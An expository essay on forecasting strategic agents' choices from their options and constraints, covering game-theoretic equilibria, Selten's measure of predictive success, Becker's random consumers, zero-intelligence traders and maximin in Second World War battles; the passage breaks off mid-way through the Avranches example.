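# Predicting the behaviour of strategic agents from their feasible options

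## What a forecast from options assumes

Strategic agents have results that depend partly on what others do, and they take this into account when they choose. Examples include chess players, firms setting prices, armies choosing a line of attack and governments bargaining over a treaty. A forecaster usually cannot see such an agent's plans, but can often find out what the agent is able to do and roughly what each option would bring it, and predict its choice from that. How much this method can predict is an old question in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on one another.

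Game theory grew out of the study of parlour games. James Waldegrave analysed the French card game Le Her in 1713, and John von Neumann published a theory of such games in 1928. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, the theory is now used both to recommend choices to the people in a situation and to predict what they will choose. A proof that some option is best for an agent is advice to that agent. It becomes a forecast only if the agent does what is best for it and the forecaster can tell which option that is.

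### Two small games

Suppose two shops on the same street, A and B, sell the same goods, and each morning each shopkeeper sets a high or low price before seeing the other's. If both charge the high price, each makes 2 (say, in hundreds of pounds a day). If both charge the low price, each makes 1. If only one charges the low price, that shop takes nearly all the customers and makes 3, while the other makes nothing. In the table, A's result comes first in each cell.

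| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges high** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A charges low** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), a description of a game needs at least the players, each player's feasible options, and how each player values the outcomes. The *feasible set* contains the options that an agent can actually take, here a high price and a low price. A *constraint* is anything that keeps an option out of that set, such as a law against selling below cost. A *payoff* is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The payoffs in the table match the takings, but they need not. If A's guilt about undercutting a friend would outweigh the extra money, A's payoff of 3 must be lowered, perhaps to 1, and A no longer gains by undercutting.

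If A and B follow their current payoffs, both will charge the low price. If B charges high, A makes 3 by charging low and 2 by charging high. If B charges low, A makes 1 by charging low and nothing by charging high. The low price is better for A whatever B does, which makes the high price a *dominated option*, and the same holds for B. Each therefore makes 1, although each would make 2 if both charged high. Game theorists call this the prisoners' dilemma.

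An agent's *beliefs* are the probabilities it gives to what others will do, or to facts it does not know. A *best response* is an option with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs, where the expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. The low price is a best response to every belief a shopkeeper could have about the other, so the forecaster can ignore those beliefs. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is for both shopkeepers to charge the low price, because at any other pair of prices, at least one of them would do better by changing only their own price.

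Matching pennies is much harder to forecast. Two players show heads or tails at the same moment. One player, the matcher, wins a penny from the other if the coins match and loses one if they differ. This is a *zero-sum game*, meaning that one player's gain always equals the other's loss. The shopkeepers' game is not zero-sum, because both lose when both cut their prices.

A player who chooses heads for certain is using a *pure strategy*, and one who chooses at random with set probabilities is using a *mixed strategy*. No pair of pure strategies in matching pennies is an equilibrium, because the losing player would have won by turning the coin over. Uneven mixing doesn't produce an equilibrium either. If the matcher knows that her opponent shows heads 60% of the time, heads brings her an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 pennies a round, and tails brings her −0.2. She therefore shows heads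 every time, and her opponent does better to switch to tails. Similar reasoning rules out every split except fifty-fifty. When both players mix fifty-fifty, each side of the coin brings an average of 0, so neither player can gain by changing. This is the game's only equilibrium, and the split is even because the stakes are even. Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. In matching pennies, though, knowing the equilibrium doesn't help anyone predict which side a player will show next.

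Each player's choice in that game depends on their beliefs, and to work out those beliefs a forecaster has to specify what the player knows about the other. A fact is mutual knowledge if every player knows it. *Common knowledge* is stronger, requiring also that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Game theorists usually assume that the players are rational, meaning that they choose best responses, and that their rationality is common knowledge.

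The extra layers of assumption are sometimes necessary. Suppose the owner of a third shop does best by charging whatever A charges, but has to choose a price before seeing A's board. A's low price is still a safe forecast, but the third owner's low price follows only if that owner knows A's payoffs and expects A to act on them. A wholesaler who has to predict the third shop's order by the same reasoning needs to know that its owner knows this.

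### The argument and its six premises

A forecast that an agent will take a particular option depends on six premises. Together they imply the forecast, and each one undermines it in a different way if false.

1. *The forecaster knows the agent's options.* If the list has a gap, the agent may act through the gap, and the forecaster will have given that action no probability at all.
2. *The forecaster knows how the agent ranks the outcomes.* Without the ranking, the forecaster can say what the agent could do but not which of those things it would want to do.
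3. *The agent takes the option that is best by that ranking, given its beliefs.* An agent that errs, follows habit or stops thinking early may take something worse, and the forecast then holds only as often as the agent gets it right.
4. *The forecaster can work out those beliefs.* Otherwise every option that is best under some belief the agent might hold stays in play.
5. *Exactly one option is then best.* If several tie, the argument gives a group of options and no reason to pick one of them.
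6. *Neither the forecast nor a wish to escape or mislead the forecaster changes the choice.* An agent that hears the forecast, or merely expects one, may do best by taking whatever the forecaster did not name.

The pricing game satisfies this list about as well as any example could, and does not even need the premise about beliefs. Only the order of the payoffs matters, so the shopkeepers still choose the low price if 3, 2, 1 and 0 become 100, 50, 2 and 1. When an agent weighs a gamble, however, its expected payoffs depend on how much better one outcome is than another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes ordinal utility, which only ranks outcomes, from cardinal utility, which also measures the distances between them. A forecaster who knows that a government prefers victory to stalemate and stalemate to defeat does not yet know what odds of victory would make it fight.

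The argument fails in matching pennies even when the forecaster knows the options, the payoffs and the beliefs. If a player thinks the opponent is equally likely to play heads or tails, both options have the same expected payoff, so neither is best. And a player who suspected that the opponent had a reliable forecast of their choice would want to do the opposite. More information about the game would not solve either problem, so it seems that not every forecasting failure is a failure to gather intelligence.

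The forecaster's role also matters, because an outside observer only forecasts, while a player must forecast and then act. Until the player acts, their problems look alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, for whom other people's acts are "just facts about an uncertain world", and an agent has degrees of belief about them as it does about natural disasters. But a player can sometimes act without a forecast. Shopkeeper A chooses the low price whatever B is planning, and a penny player who really tosses the coin will average zero against any opponent. The observer can't skip the forecast, because forecasting is the observer's only task.

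An observer can, however, keep the forecast private. A matcher who notices that her opponent shows heads 60% of the time, and shows heads every round to exploit it, also teaches the opponent to drop the habit. A spectator who noticed the same habit and told nobody could keep predicting correctly. The assumption that the forecast does not affect the choice is therefore much safer for a historian or a silent onlooker than for an opponent.

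### Four kinds of forecast

When a premise fails, a forecaster can usually still make a less ambitious forecast, of which there are four kinds.

The most ambitious kind of forecast specifies one action, such as shop A charging the low price. A set forecast only narrows the choice to a stated group of options. For example, an army will come by the coast road or over the pass, but not through the marsh. This can be enough for a defender if the same deployment covers both routes. A probability forecast gives each option a probability, such as 50% for heads. A forecast of an aggregate pattern gives the number of agents who will do something without identifying them. If a thousand players each toss a fair coin independently, the number of heads will fall between 469 and 531 about nineteen times in twenty, although nobody can predict any single toss with better than even odds.

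*Prediction Analysis of Economic Models* (Hildebrand, Laing and Rosenthal, 1980) points out that solutions in game theory are typically sets, since a game may have several equilibria, and that narrowing the set to a single point usually takes strong additional assumptions. It also warns that a wider set is easier to hit, and that a prediction allowing every possible outcome is scientifically worthless because it can never be wrong. Counting errors is therefore not enough to evaluate a forecast that names a set of outcomes.

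Hildebrand and colleagues took their own example from 24 years of Dutch data on the money supply and consumer prices. A strict forecast, that prices always move in the same direction as the money supply, was wrong in seven of the years. A looser one, that the money supply sets only a lower limit to the movement of prices, was wrong in four. If the same predictions had been made without looking at the money supply, the strict forecast would have been wrong about 58% of the time and the looser one about 34%. Both forecasts therefore removed almost exactly half of the errors, and the researchers thought the strict forecast's greater precision well worth its tiny loss in success.

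### Scoring a forecast that allows several options

A simpler score is now common in experimental economics. Reinhard Selten, who later shared a Nobel prize with Nash, had introduced it with Wilhelm Krischker in 1983, and Selten (1991), in *Properties of a measure of predictive success*, supplied its axioms. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, sets out the definition. Let *r*, the hit rate, be the share of observations that fall inside the set the forecast allowed. Let *a*, the area, be the share of all possible outcomes that the forecast allowed. The score is

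*m* = *r* − *a*.

If a forecast allows two of an agent's three options and is right 80% of the time, its score is 0.80 − 0.67 = 0.13. The 0.67 is how often two options picked at random would include the agent's choice, so the forecaster's knowledge accounts for only the remaining 13 percentage points. Picking at random scores zero on average, and a forecast that allows every option or none also scores zero.

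Whether the forecaster should have been bolder depends on how the 80% divides. Suppose the agent took the first option 50% of the time, the second 30% and the third 20%.

| Options allowed | Hit rate | Area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| First and second | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| All three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The one-option forecast scores higher, even though it is wrong half the time, because adding the second option raises the hit rate by 30 points but the area by 33. In general, the best set under this score contains exactly the outcomes that occur more often than average, which was Selten's reason for using a difference. Dividing *r* by *a* instead would always give the highest score to naming only the most likely outcome. Another candidate, (*r* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), would give the highest score to allowing everything except the least likely outcome.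 On the numbers above, the two-option forecast scores higher under this formula, by 0.40 to 0.25.

*Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) still uses the measure in this form to assess theories of how people choose from menus. The hit rate is the share of human subjects whose choices a theory explains perfectly, and the area is the same share for synthetic subjects. In one data set, at least one of three families of models fitted the choices of 77 of 82 people, or 94%. That figure would be unimpressive if the models had fitted the same share of synthetic subjects.

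Selten's measure treats all misses alike, so a forecaster gets no credit for having thought a surprise fairly likely, and it cannot grade probabilities. Cueva proposes a replacement based on data compression, which measures how much a forecast shortens the description of what happened. On that scale the two-option forecast above, with its 80% hit rate, scores only about 0.03. The two measures can also give opposite answers about whether a theory has any value. When Cueva reanalysed an experiment on a prisoners' dilemma in which one player moves first, the best of the set forecasts scored positive on Selten's measure and negative on the new one.

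Another weakness matters particularly for forecasts from options. The area is a share of the list of possible outcomes, and somebody has to write that list. If they add seven options that the agent would never or could never take, the same forecast allows two options out of ten instead of two out of three. It is still right 80% of the time, but its score rises from 0.13 to 0.60, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about the agent.

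## How much constraints predict without assuming rationality

A forecaster can sometimes predict behaviour without assuming that an agent takes its best option, or even knowing how the agent ranks the outcomes. Someone with 20 pounds in cash and no credit will not spend 30 pounds tonight, however clever or foolish they are. That forecast only rules out an action. The economist Gary Becker went further in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), arguing that constraints also explain which way people's purchases move when prices change, a pattern that economists usually attribute to rational choice.

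### Shoppers who buy at random

According to the law of demand, people buy less of a good when its price rises. In the textbook explanation, each shopper has stable preferences and picks the affordable basket that ranks highest. Becker's shopper also spends the whole budget, but picks at random from the budget line, which contains every combination of goods that costs exactly the budget, each equally likely to be chosen.

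Suppose the shopper has an income of 100 and rice costs 5 a kilo. The shopper can buy anything from 0 to 20 kilos, buys 10 on average, and spends the rest of the money on other goods. If the price rises to 10, the shopper can buy at most 10 kilos and the average purchase falls to 5, even though the shopper hasn't compared any prices.

If a thousand such shoppers face the lower price, their average purchase will lie between 9.6 and 10.4 kilos about nineteen times in twenty. Individual shoppers are much harder to predict than this average, and about one in four will buy more rice after the price doubles than before.

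Purchases fall partly because the price rise makes shoppers poorer, so Becker also considered shoppers whose income rises enough for them to still afford the old average basket. That basket, 10 kilos of rice with 50 left for other goods, costs 150 at the new price. With an income of 150, shoppers can buy between 0 and 15 kilos, and their average is 7.5. The rise in the price of rice relative to other goods therefore reduces purchases by a quarter on its own.

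Becker's other type of shopper is inert and repeats the last purchase whenever possible. After the compensated price rise, someone with an income of 150 who used to buy 4 kilos and keep 80 for other goods can still do so, because that basket now costs 120. Someone who used to buy 18 kilos cannot, because 150 now buys only 15. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013) explain in *The economic consequences of homo economicus* that average purchases of the dearer good fall because heavy buyers have to buy less while light buyers can buy the same amount as before.

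The random picks do not have to be equally likely. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, lets *α* be the share of income that a shopper happens to spend on the good. If *I* is income, *p* is the price and *ᾱ* is the average share, the average purchase is

*ᾱI*/*p*,

which falls as *p* rises. If shoppers spend 30% of their income on rice on average, they buy 6 kilos at the lower price and 3 at the higher one.

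This proof assumes that the average share stays the same when the price changes. If shoppers spent 20% of their income on rice at the lower price and 60% at the higher one, their average purchase would rise from 4 kilos to 6 without anyone exceeding their budget. The budget alone implies only that nobody can buy more than 10 kilos at the higher price. Becker's result therefore also requires an assumption about behaviour, though a much weaker one than rationality. Shoppers must not respond to a higher price by shifting so much of their spending towards the good that they buy at least as much of it as before.

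The formula is also little help in predicting the size of the response, because it implies that doubling a price halves purchases, whether the good is insulin or chocolate. To estimate how much less people will buy, a forecaster still has to learn something about them.

Becker thought his result should change how economists interpret their evidence. *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium* (Murray, 2024) quotes him as writing that households behave "as if" they were irrational as well as "as if" they were rational, because demand that falls as prices rise supports both descriptions equally. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) takes this further than Becker would have liked. It argues that market behaviour depends on constraints that institutions impose, such as the rule that shoppers can't spend more than they have, and that different institutions would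 produce different economic laws. On this view, a forecaster should study institutions before studying how the people in them think.

### Where the prices come from

In the example above, the price of rice doubles without explanation. Israel Kirzner, an economist of the Austrian school, which explains markets through individuals' knowledge and plans, objected that Becker had left out the people who change prices. As Langlois (2009) summarises the objection in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, Becker's shoppers take prices as given, so somebody else has to set them, presumably firms that notice changes and respond rationally.

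Suppose a thousand shoppers who choose at random want 10,000 kilos of rice at a price of 5, but the shops have only 8,000. At a price of 6.25, the shoppers would want exactly 8,000. In an ordinary market, shoppers who went home without rice might offer more the next day, or shopkeepers with empty shelves might realise they could charge more. Kirzner thought prices moved towards the right level because people revised plans that had failed. If everyone chooses at random or repeats yesterday's choice, nothing pushes the price towards 6.25.

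Becker published a short reply in February 1963, and Kirzner published a rejoinder, but neither persuaded the other. According to Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, Becker did not acknowledge the problem of how prices arise in his reply. They suspect that he was tacitly relying on an imaginary auctioneer who calls out prices until supply matches demand, a standard device in economics.

Peter Boettke and Frédéric Sautet, who reprinted the exchange in their 2009 edition of Kirzner's *The Economic Point of View* (1960), emphasise a different objection. In their account, Kirzner replied that Becker had implicitly assumed that people pursue objectives, which already makes them rational. This seems less convincing than the objection about prices, because it is hard to say what objective a shopper who chooses by lottery is pursuing. But even the objection about prices doesn't refute all of Becker's forecast.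 An outside observer who sees that the price has risen can still predict that random shoppers will buy less on average, though the observer can't use the same model to predict the price.

### Traders with no intelligence

In a double auction, buyers call out bids and sellers call out offers at any time, and a trade takes place when a bid and an offer meet. Vernon Smith reported in 1962 that people trading for money in such auctions reached prices close to the equilibrium price, at which buyers want exactly as much as sellers will supply. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the people with programs that made random bids and offers. Their results suggested that prices might approach equilibrium even without purposeful traders.

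Each buying program had a value for the good and each selling program had a cost. In one version, a buyer could bid anything between zero and its value, and a seller could ask anything between its cost and a fixed upper limit, so neither could trade at a loss. In the other version, buyers could also bid above their values and sellers could ask below their costs. Gode and Sunder compared the efficiency of the two markets, meaning the traders' combined gains as a share of the maximum possible.

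A small example shows why the no-loss rule matters. Suppose three buyers value a good at 10, 9 and 3, and three sellers can supply one unit each at costs of 4, 5 and 11. The largest possible gain is 10, reached when the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers (10 + 9 − 4 − 5). If nobody may trade at a loss, the third buyer can bid at most 3, which is too low for any seller, and the third seller must ask at least 11, which is too high for any buyer. The other four can bid at random, and efficiency is still 100% once they have all traded. Without the rule, the third buyer and third seller will eventually trade too, which reduces the total gain to 2 (22 − 20) and efficiency to 20%, whoever trades with whom.

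The rule does not always work this well. If the third buyer valued the good at 6, he could win a unit with a lucky bid that should have gone to the buyer who valued it at 9, reducing the total gain to 7.

In Gode and Sunder's auctions, the no-loss rule was enough to raise the efficiency of trading by random programs close to 100%, about the level that human traders reach in the laboratory. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure and does not depend on the traders' motives, intelligence or learning. Prices also seemed to settle near equilibrium by the end of a trading period. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer take this as an answer to Kirzner, since the rules of the market appeared to produce the convergence he attributed to purposeful traders.

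The claim about prices has held up less well than the claim about efficiency. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten showed that random traders' average prices can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not symmetrical, and that a probability calculation made in advance can predict how far. In an extreme case, every seller has a cost of 50, every buyer values the good at 100, and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition among the sellers should bring the price down to 50. But random sellers never ask for less than 50 and almost always ask for more, so the average price is higher. Every sale still produces a gain of 50, so the market can be perfectly efficient at the wrong price. Cliff and Bruten also designed slightly cleverer traders that adjusted to what happened in the market, and their prices did converge to equilibrium.

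*Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* goes further and argues that prices do not converge even in Gode and Sunder's own simulations. It also calls their budget constraint unnatural because the constraint requires that a buyer never have more money than the good is worth to her. This objection seems right, since a real budget stops people from spending money they don't have but doesn't stop them from making a bad bargain. Gode and Sunder wrote a small piece of rational behaviour, refusing to trade at a loss, into the rules of the market. Their result therefore shows how much a market can achieve with very little rationality, rather than with none.

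*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the original simulations and found that the efficiency result also depended crucially on an assumption about the trading procedure that nobody had noticed. *Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency* simulated smarter traders and found that they did not necessarily make the market more efficient, and that restricting what they could do sometimes improved it.

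Random traders have still helped explain things that standard theory gets wrong. In laboratory auctions, a legal maximum price makes a difference even when it is above the equilibrium price. Standard theory predicts no effect, since nobody needs to charge that much, but random traders reproduce the main features of the effect. The limit cuts off the highest bids and offers, which changes the prices at which traders happen to meet, without any of them thinking about the limit.

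### What consistency adds

Instead of assuming random choice or full rationality, a forecaster might assume only that an agent's choices are consistent with each other. Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference takes this approach. Its simplest assumption, the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, is that a buyer who chose one basket when a second was affordable will never choose the second when the first is affordable. To apply the axiom, the forecaster needs to know the buyer's earlier choices but not the reasons for them.

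Suppose two goods each cost 1, and a buyer with an income of 10 chooses 6 units of the first and 4 of the second. The price of the first good then rises to 2 and the buyer's income to 16. The old basket now costs 2 × 6 + 4 = 16, so the buyer can still just afford it. If the buyer spends everything, they can buy between 0 and 8 units of the first good.

The weak axiom rules out anything above 6. Let *x* be the number of units of the first good in the new basket, so that 16 − 2*x* is the number of units of the second. At the old prices, this basket would have cost

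*x* + (16 − 2*x*) = 16 − *x*.

If *x* is more than 6, the new basket would originally have cost less than 10. The buyer could have afforded it then but chose the old basket, so choosing the new one now would be inconsistent. The forecast is therefore that *x* is at most 6 units.

Consistency rules out a quarter of the range that the budget allows. If every buyer obeyed the axiom, this forecast would have a hit rate of 1, an area of 0.75 and a score of 0.25 on Selten's measure. A shopper who chose at random from the new budget line would break the axiom a quarter of the time, but the *average* purchases of such shoppers would obey it. Peck shows that these averages are the same as the purchases of a rational consumer who always spends the same share of income on each good.

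How much the axiom adds depends on how the constraint has moved. If the buyer's income had stayed at 10, the higher price would have limited them to 5 units of the first good. The budget alone would have forced a reduction from 6, and the axiom would have added nothing because the buyer could no longer have afforded the old basket. The two kinds of forecast therefore complement each other, since the axiom narrows the prediction when the buyer can still afford the old basket.

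Economists now use Becker's random shopper as a benchmark for such tests. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used it as the alternative to rational choice. If random shoppers would usually pass a consistency test on a given set of budgets, a human subject's passing it is weak evidence of rationality. The paper also argues that economists have relied too heavily on the defence that people behave "as if" they were rational, and that this has made their experiments worse. Economists have also devised consistency tests for games.

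People choose from one budget at a time, and Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer report the objection that tastes may change between choices, so a buyer who takes 7 units may have been consistent at each moment and simply come to like the good more. They also retell Amartya Sen's example of two children and two apples. One child would have taken the smaller apple if he had chosen first, because he thinks it polite to leave the larger one. A forecaster who inferred that he prefers small apples might correctly predict his choice the next time he shares, but would probably be wrong when he chose an apple for himself from a full bowl.

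### Situations with one exit

Philosophers have tried to say more generally when a description of someone's situation is enough to predict what they will do. Karl Popper recommended a method he called *situational analysis*, in which the social scientist describes an agent's aims, knowledge and circumstances in enough detail that the action follows as the appropriate response. Popper assumed that people act appropriately to their situation, but he considered this principle nearly empty and accepted that it was not always true. He intended most of the explanation to come from the description of the situation.

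Predicting behaviour from constraints works best when the situation leaves only one sensible option. Spiro Latsis (1972) called these *single-exit* situations, as opposed to *multiple-exit* situations, where several options remain reasonable. His standard example of a single-exit situation was a firm under perfect competition, which has so many rivals selling the same product that it cannot affect the price. Langlois (1985), in *Knowledge and Rationality in the Austrian School*, describes the single-exit approach as "situational determinism", in which an agent's ends and means leave only one rational thing to do.

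Suppose the market price is 9 a tonne. The firm's first tonne costs 2 to produce, and each further tonne costs 2 more than the one before. Each of the first four tonnes sells for more than it costs, but the fifth costs 10. The firm earns 16 before overheads if it produces four tonnes, 15 if it produces three or five, and less at any other quantity.

If overheads are 16, producing four tonnes just covers them and every other quantity loses money. A forecaster can then predict that the surviving firms will produce four tonnes, without assuming that anyone in them did the calculation. Some may have worked it out, and others may have copied a neighbour or guessed. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that markets select firms that make some profit, whatever their reasons for doing what they do. The forecast applies only to the survivors, though, and takes time to come true, because a badly run firm can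 still produce seven tonnes at a loss in the first year.

The forecast also becomes less precise as the pressure eases. If overheads are only 10, the firm can produce any whole number of tonnes from two to six without making a loss. The need to survive then narrows the forecast only to those five quantities. To predict exactly four tonnes, a forecaster has to assume that the firm is trying to maximise profit.

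Even a firm that maximises profit can be hard to predict when it has a rival. Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 1 a tonne, with no overheads, and the price is 13 minus their combined output. If the rival produces nothing, the first firm does best to produce 6 tonnes. If the rival produces 4, its best output is also 4, and if the rival produces 6, its best output is 3. The forecaster knows the costs, the options and the firm's aim, but also needs to know what the firm expects its rival to do. The risk of bankruptcy doesn't narrow the forecast much, because against a rival producing 4 tonnes the firm avoids a loss at any output up to 8. The two firms might also agree to produce 3 tonnes each, which would earn them 18 each instead of the 16 they would earn by producing 4.

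An agent with a rival may still have only one exit. The two shopkeepers in the pricing game affected each other's takings, but each did better with the low price whatever the other charged. The second firm's situation is harder because its best output changes with its beliefs.

Debra Satz and John Ferejohn gave the idea its most general form in "Rational Choice and Social Theory" (1994). They hold that rational choice theory is "most credible under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained" (quoted in Protevi 2016, *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*). In such conditions, they argue, a theorist can infer people's interests from their position in a social structure without investigating their psychology. Competition for scarce resources removes firms that do not behave as if they were maximising profit. They think political parties are much more predictable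 than individual voters because competition affects parties in a similar way. Structural theories of world politics apply the same reasoning to states.

Another of their examples comes from James Scott's work on peasants living at the edge of starvation, who try above all to avoid risk. Suppose a family needs 8 sacks of grain a year to survive. Its usual seed reliably produces 10 sacks, while a new seed is equally likely to produce 20 or 4. The new seed yields 12 sacks on average, but the family would starve half the time, so a forecaster can be fairly confident that the family will plant the usual seed. A farmer with a full barn might reasonably plant either, so the forecaster would need to know that farmer's attitude to risk to predict the choice.

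As Protevi also notes, Satz and Ferejohn's claim has the odd consequence that a theory of choice predicts best where people have the least choice. A theorist who concludes from this predictive success that people are natural maximisers has mistaken an effect of the constraints for a fact about psychology. In a separate article, Ferejohn and Satz allow that the mechanism behind people's actions may be independent of context only within certain kinds of choice.

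An agent seems to be "severely constrained" in the relevant sense only when every option except one carries a heavy penalty, whatever others do. Having few options is not enough. A player in matching pennies has only two, and nobody can reliably predict which one a good player will take. The peasant family also has two, but is easy to predict because one of them risks starvation regardless of what anyone else does.

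Agents may also need time to find the exit. Langlois quotes the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who called the assumption of prompt and rational conduct a fiction, but one close enough to reality "if things have time to hammer logic into men." Schumpeter thought that a peasant sold his calf as cunningly as a stockbroker sold shares, because long experience had eliminated the habits that didn't work. He didn't expect this of an entrepreneur trying something new, who has to plan consciously and will make kinds of mistakes that custom prevents. The entrepreneur may also create a new option. If one of the competing firms above finds a process that makes every tonne for 3, four tonnes is no longer its best output, and a forecaster who knew only the old costs would have no reason to expect the change.

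## Listing an opponent's options and preparing for the worst

A forecaster who has never heard of a firm's new process cannot list it among the things the firm might do. Military planners have the same problem with their enemies, and they have tried to address it by making listing the enemy's options a formal step in planning. American officers used a procedure called the *estimate of the situation*, which went through several editions from 1910. *Sound Military Decision* (1936), from the U.S. Naval War College, kept its essential features.

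By 1950 the procedure had five steps. The commander stated the mission, described the situation and the courses of action open to each side, worked out the likely result of each of his courses against each of the enemy's, compared his own courses, and decided. Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, found that the US Army's version had hardly changed in fifty years, apart from an extra step at the start for receiving the mission and one at the end for writing the orders.

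### Capabilities and intentions

A commander can plan against what the enemy is able to do or against what he thinks the enemy intends. US doctrine favoured the first approach. Commanders were to choose the course that offered "the greatest promise of success in view of the enemy's capabilities" (Haywood, 1954, *Military Decision and Game Theory*). This approach is appealing because tanks, fuel and roads are hard to hide and slow to change, whereas a general can change his mind overnight and has good reason to deceive his opponent about his plans.

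Oliver Haywood, a former US colonel, argued that this doctrine closely resembled a rule from von Neumann's theory of games. The rule is now called *maximin*. For each of their own options, planners find the worst result that any enemy option could bring, and then they choose the option whose worst result is best. If *aᵢⱼ* is the planner's payoff when the planner takes option *i* and the enemy takes option *j*, maximin selects the *i* with the highest value of

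minⱼ *aᵢⱼ*.

The maximin rule doesn't use probabilities. O'Neill writes in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (1990) that the founders of game theory developed such strategies to avoid having to assume how likely each of the adversary's moves was. A planner who uses maximin acts as though the enemy will discover the plan and then do whatever hurts the planner most.

The planner must still use judgement to list the enemy's options and to assign a value to each combination of the two sides' options. Cantwell points out that the Army had no official method for valuing the outcomes of a battle, and he proposes a ten-step one. Assigning these values also reintroduces the enemy's intentions, because planners usually assume that the enemy wants whatever is worst for them, which is a reasonable guess in most battles.

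### The Battle of the Bismarck Sea

Haywood tested the analogy on two battles of the Second World War. Early in 1943, the Japanese were preparing to ship troops from Rabaul, on the island of New Britain, to Lae in New Guinea. General George Kenney, who commanded the Allied air forces in the area, had orders to destroy the convoy. *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea* (Bainbridge, 2016) explains that the Americans had learned from intercepted radio messages where the convoy would start, where it was going and when. They did not know whether it would sail north or south of New Britain.

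The voyage would take three days by either route. Kenney had to concentrate his aircraft on one side, and if he chose the wrong one he would lose a day moving them. Bad weather would also hide the convoy for a day if it went north. The table gives the expected days of bombing from Haywood's paper, as reproduced in Koudela's *A gazdaságtudomány ajándéka a nemzetbiztonságnak*, with the worst case for each side added.

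| | Convoy goes north | Convoy goes south | Kenney's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kenney searches north** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Kenney searches south** | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Convoy's worst case** | 2 | 3 | |

Maximin lets us work out each side's choice from the table. Kenney gets at least two days of bombing by searching north and might get only one by searching south, so he searches north. The Japanese want as little bombing as possible. They face at most two days of it if they go north and at most three if they go south, so they go north. Without the table, it is easy to reason in circles: the convoy should hide in the bad weather, but Kenney will expect that, so perhaps it should take the sunny route, but Kenney may expect that too.

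These two cautious choices form a Nash equilibrium because neither side would gain by switching alone. Kenney would lose a day of bombing if he switched to the south, and the convoy would still face two days of bombing if it switched.

In a zero-sum game, the two sides' cautious choices form a stable pair if the highest result the planner can guarantee equals the lowest limit the enemy can place on the planner's result. The first number can't exceed the second, because any row and any column of the table share a cell, so the lowest number in the row is never higher than the highest number in the column. When the two numbers are equal, as they are here at 2, the cautious choices meet in a cell that is the lowest in its row and the highest in its column, so neither side can gain by switching alone.

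The forecast for the convoy assumes that the Japanese were at least slightly unsure whether Kenney would search north. If they had been certain he would, they would have expected two days of bombing on either route and had no reason to prefer one. The northern route is better only because Kenney might search south, and even a slight chance of that is enough to favour it.

Kenney might also have ignored the doctrine and acted on a guess about Japanese intentions. Suppose he thought the convoy would go south with probability *q*. Searching north would bring two days of bombing whatever happened, while searching south would bring an average of

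1 × (1 − *q*) + 3 × *q* = 1 + 2*q*

days, which is more than two if *q* is above one half. At *q* = 0.7 the average would be 2.4 days, with a 30% chance of getting only one. Haywood thought that this was a practical use for game theory, because it let a commander see what he was risking by acting on an estimate of the enemy's intentions.

Kenney sent his aircraft north, where his scouts found the convoy. The attack sank all the troop transports and half of the escorting warships. The forecast was right, but a random guess between the two routes would have had an even chance of being right, and Haywood already knew the battle's result when he explained it.

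The Japanese may have chosen the right route despite their heavy losses. Koudela notes that a similar voyage had succeeded two months earlier and that the Japanese did not know the Americans would use a new bombing technique. Their estimate of the days of bombing could be correct even though they badly underestimated the damage each day would do, and two days of bombing were still better than three. But if they had known about the technique, they might have kept the convoy in port, an option the table does not include.

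### Avranches

The second battle took place in France in August 1944. American forces had broken out of Normandy through a narrow gap near the town of Avranches, between the German army and the sea. Schellenberg treats the situation as a game of pure conflict, in which whatever is good for one side is bad for the other. General Omar Bradley could use his available troops to reinforce the gap, send them east to harass a German retreat, or hold them where they were for a day. Field Marshal Günther von Kluge, the German commander, could attack the gap or withdraw.

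Haywood described the six outcomes in words. Here they are ranked from 1 (worst for Bradley) to 6 (best).

| | Von Kluge attacks | Von Kluge withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| **Bradley reinforces the gap** | 2: gap holds | 3: weak pressure on the retreat |
| **Bradley sends troops east** | 1: Germans close the gap | 5: strong pressure on the retreat |
| **Bradley holds for a day** | 6: gap holds and Germans are encircled | 4: moderate pressure on the retreat |

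Ranks are enough here because applying maximin requires knowing only which outcomes are worse than others. Bradley's worst case is 2 if he reinforces the gap, 1 if he goes east and 4 if he holds, so under maximin he holds. Von Kluge wants a low number. His worst case is 6 if he attacks and 5 if he withdraws, so under the same rule he withdraws.

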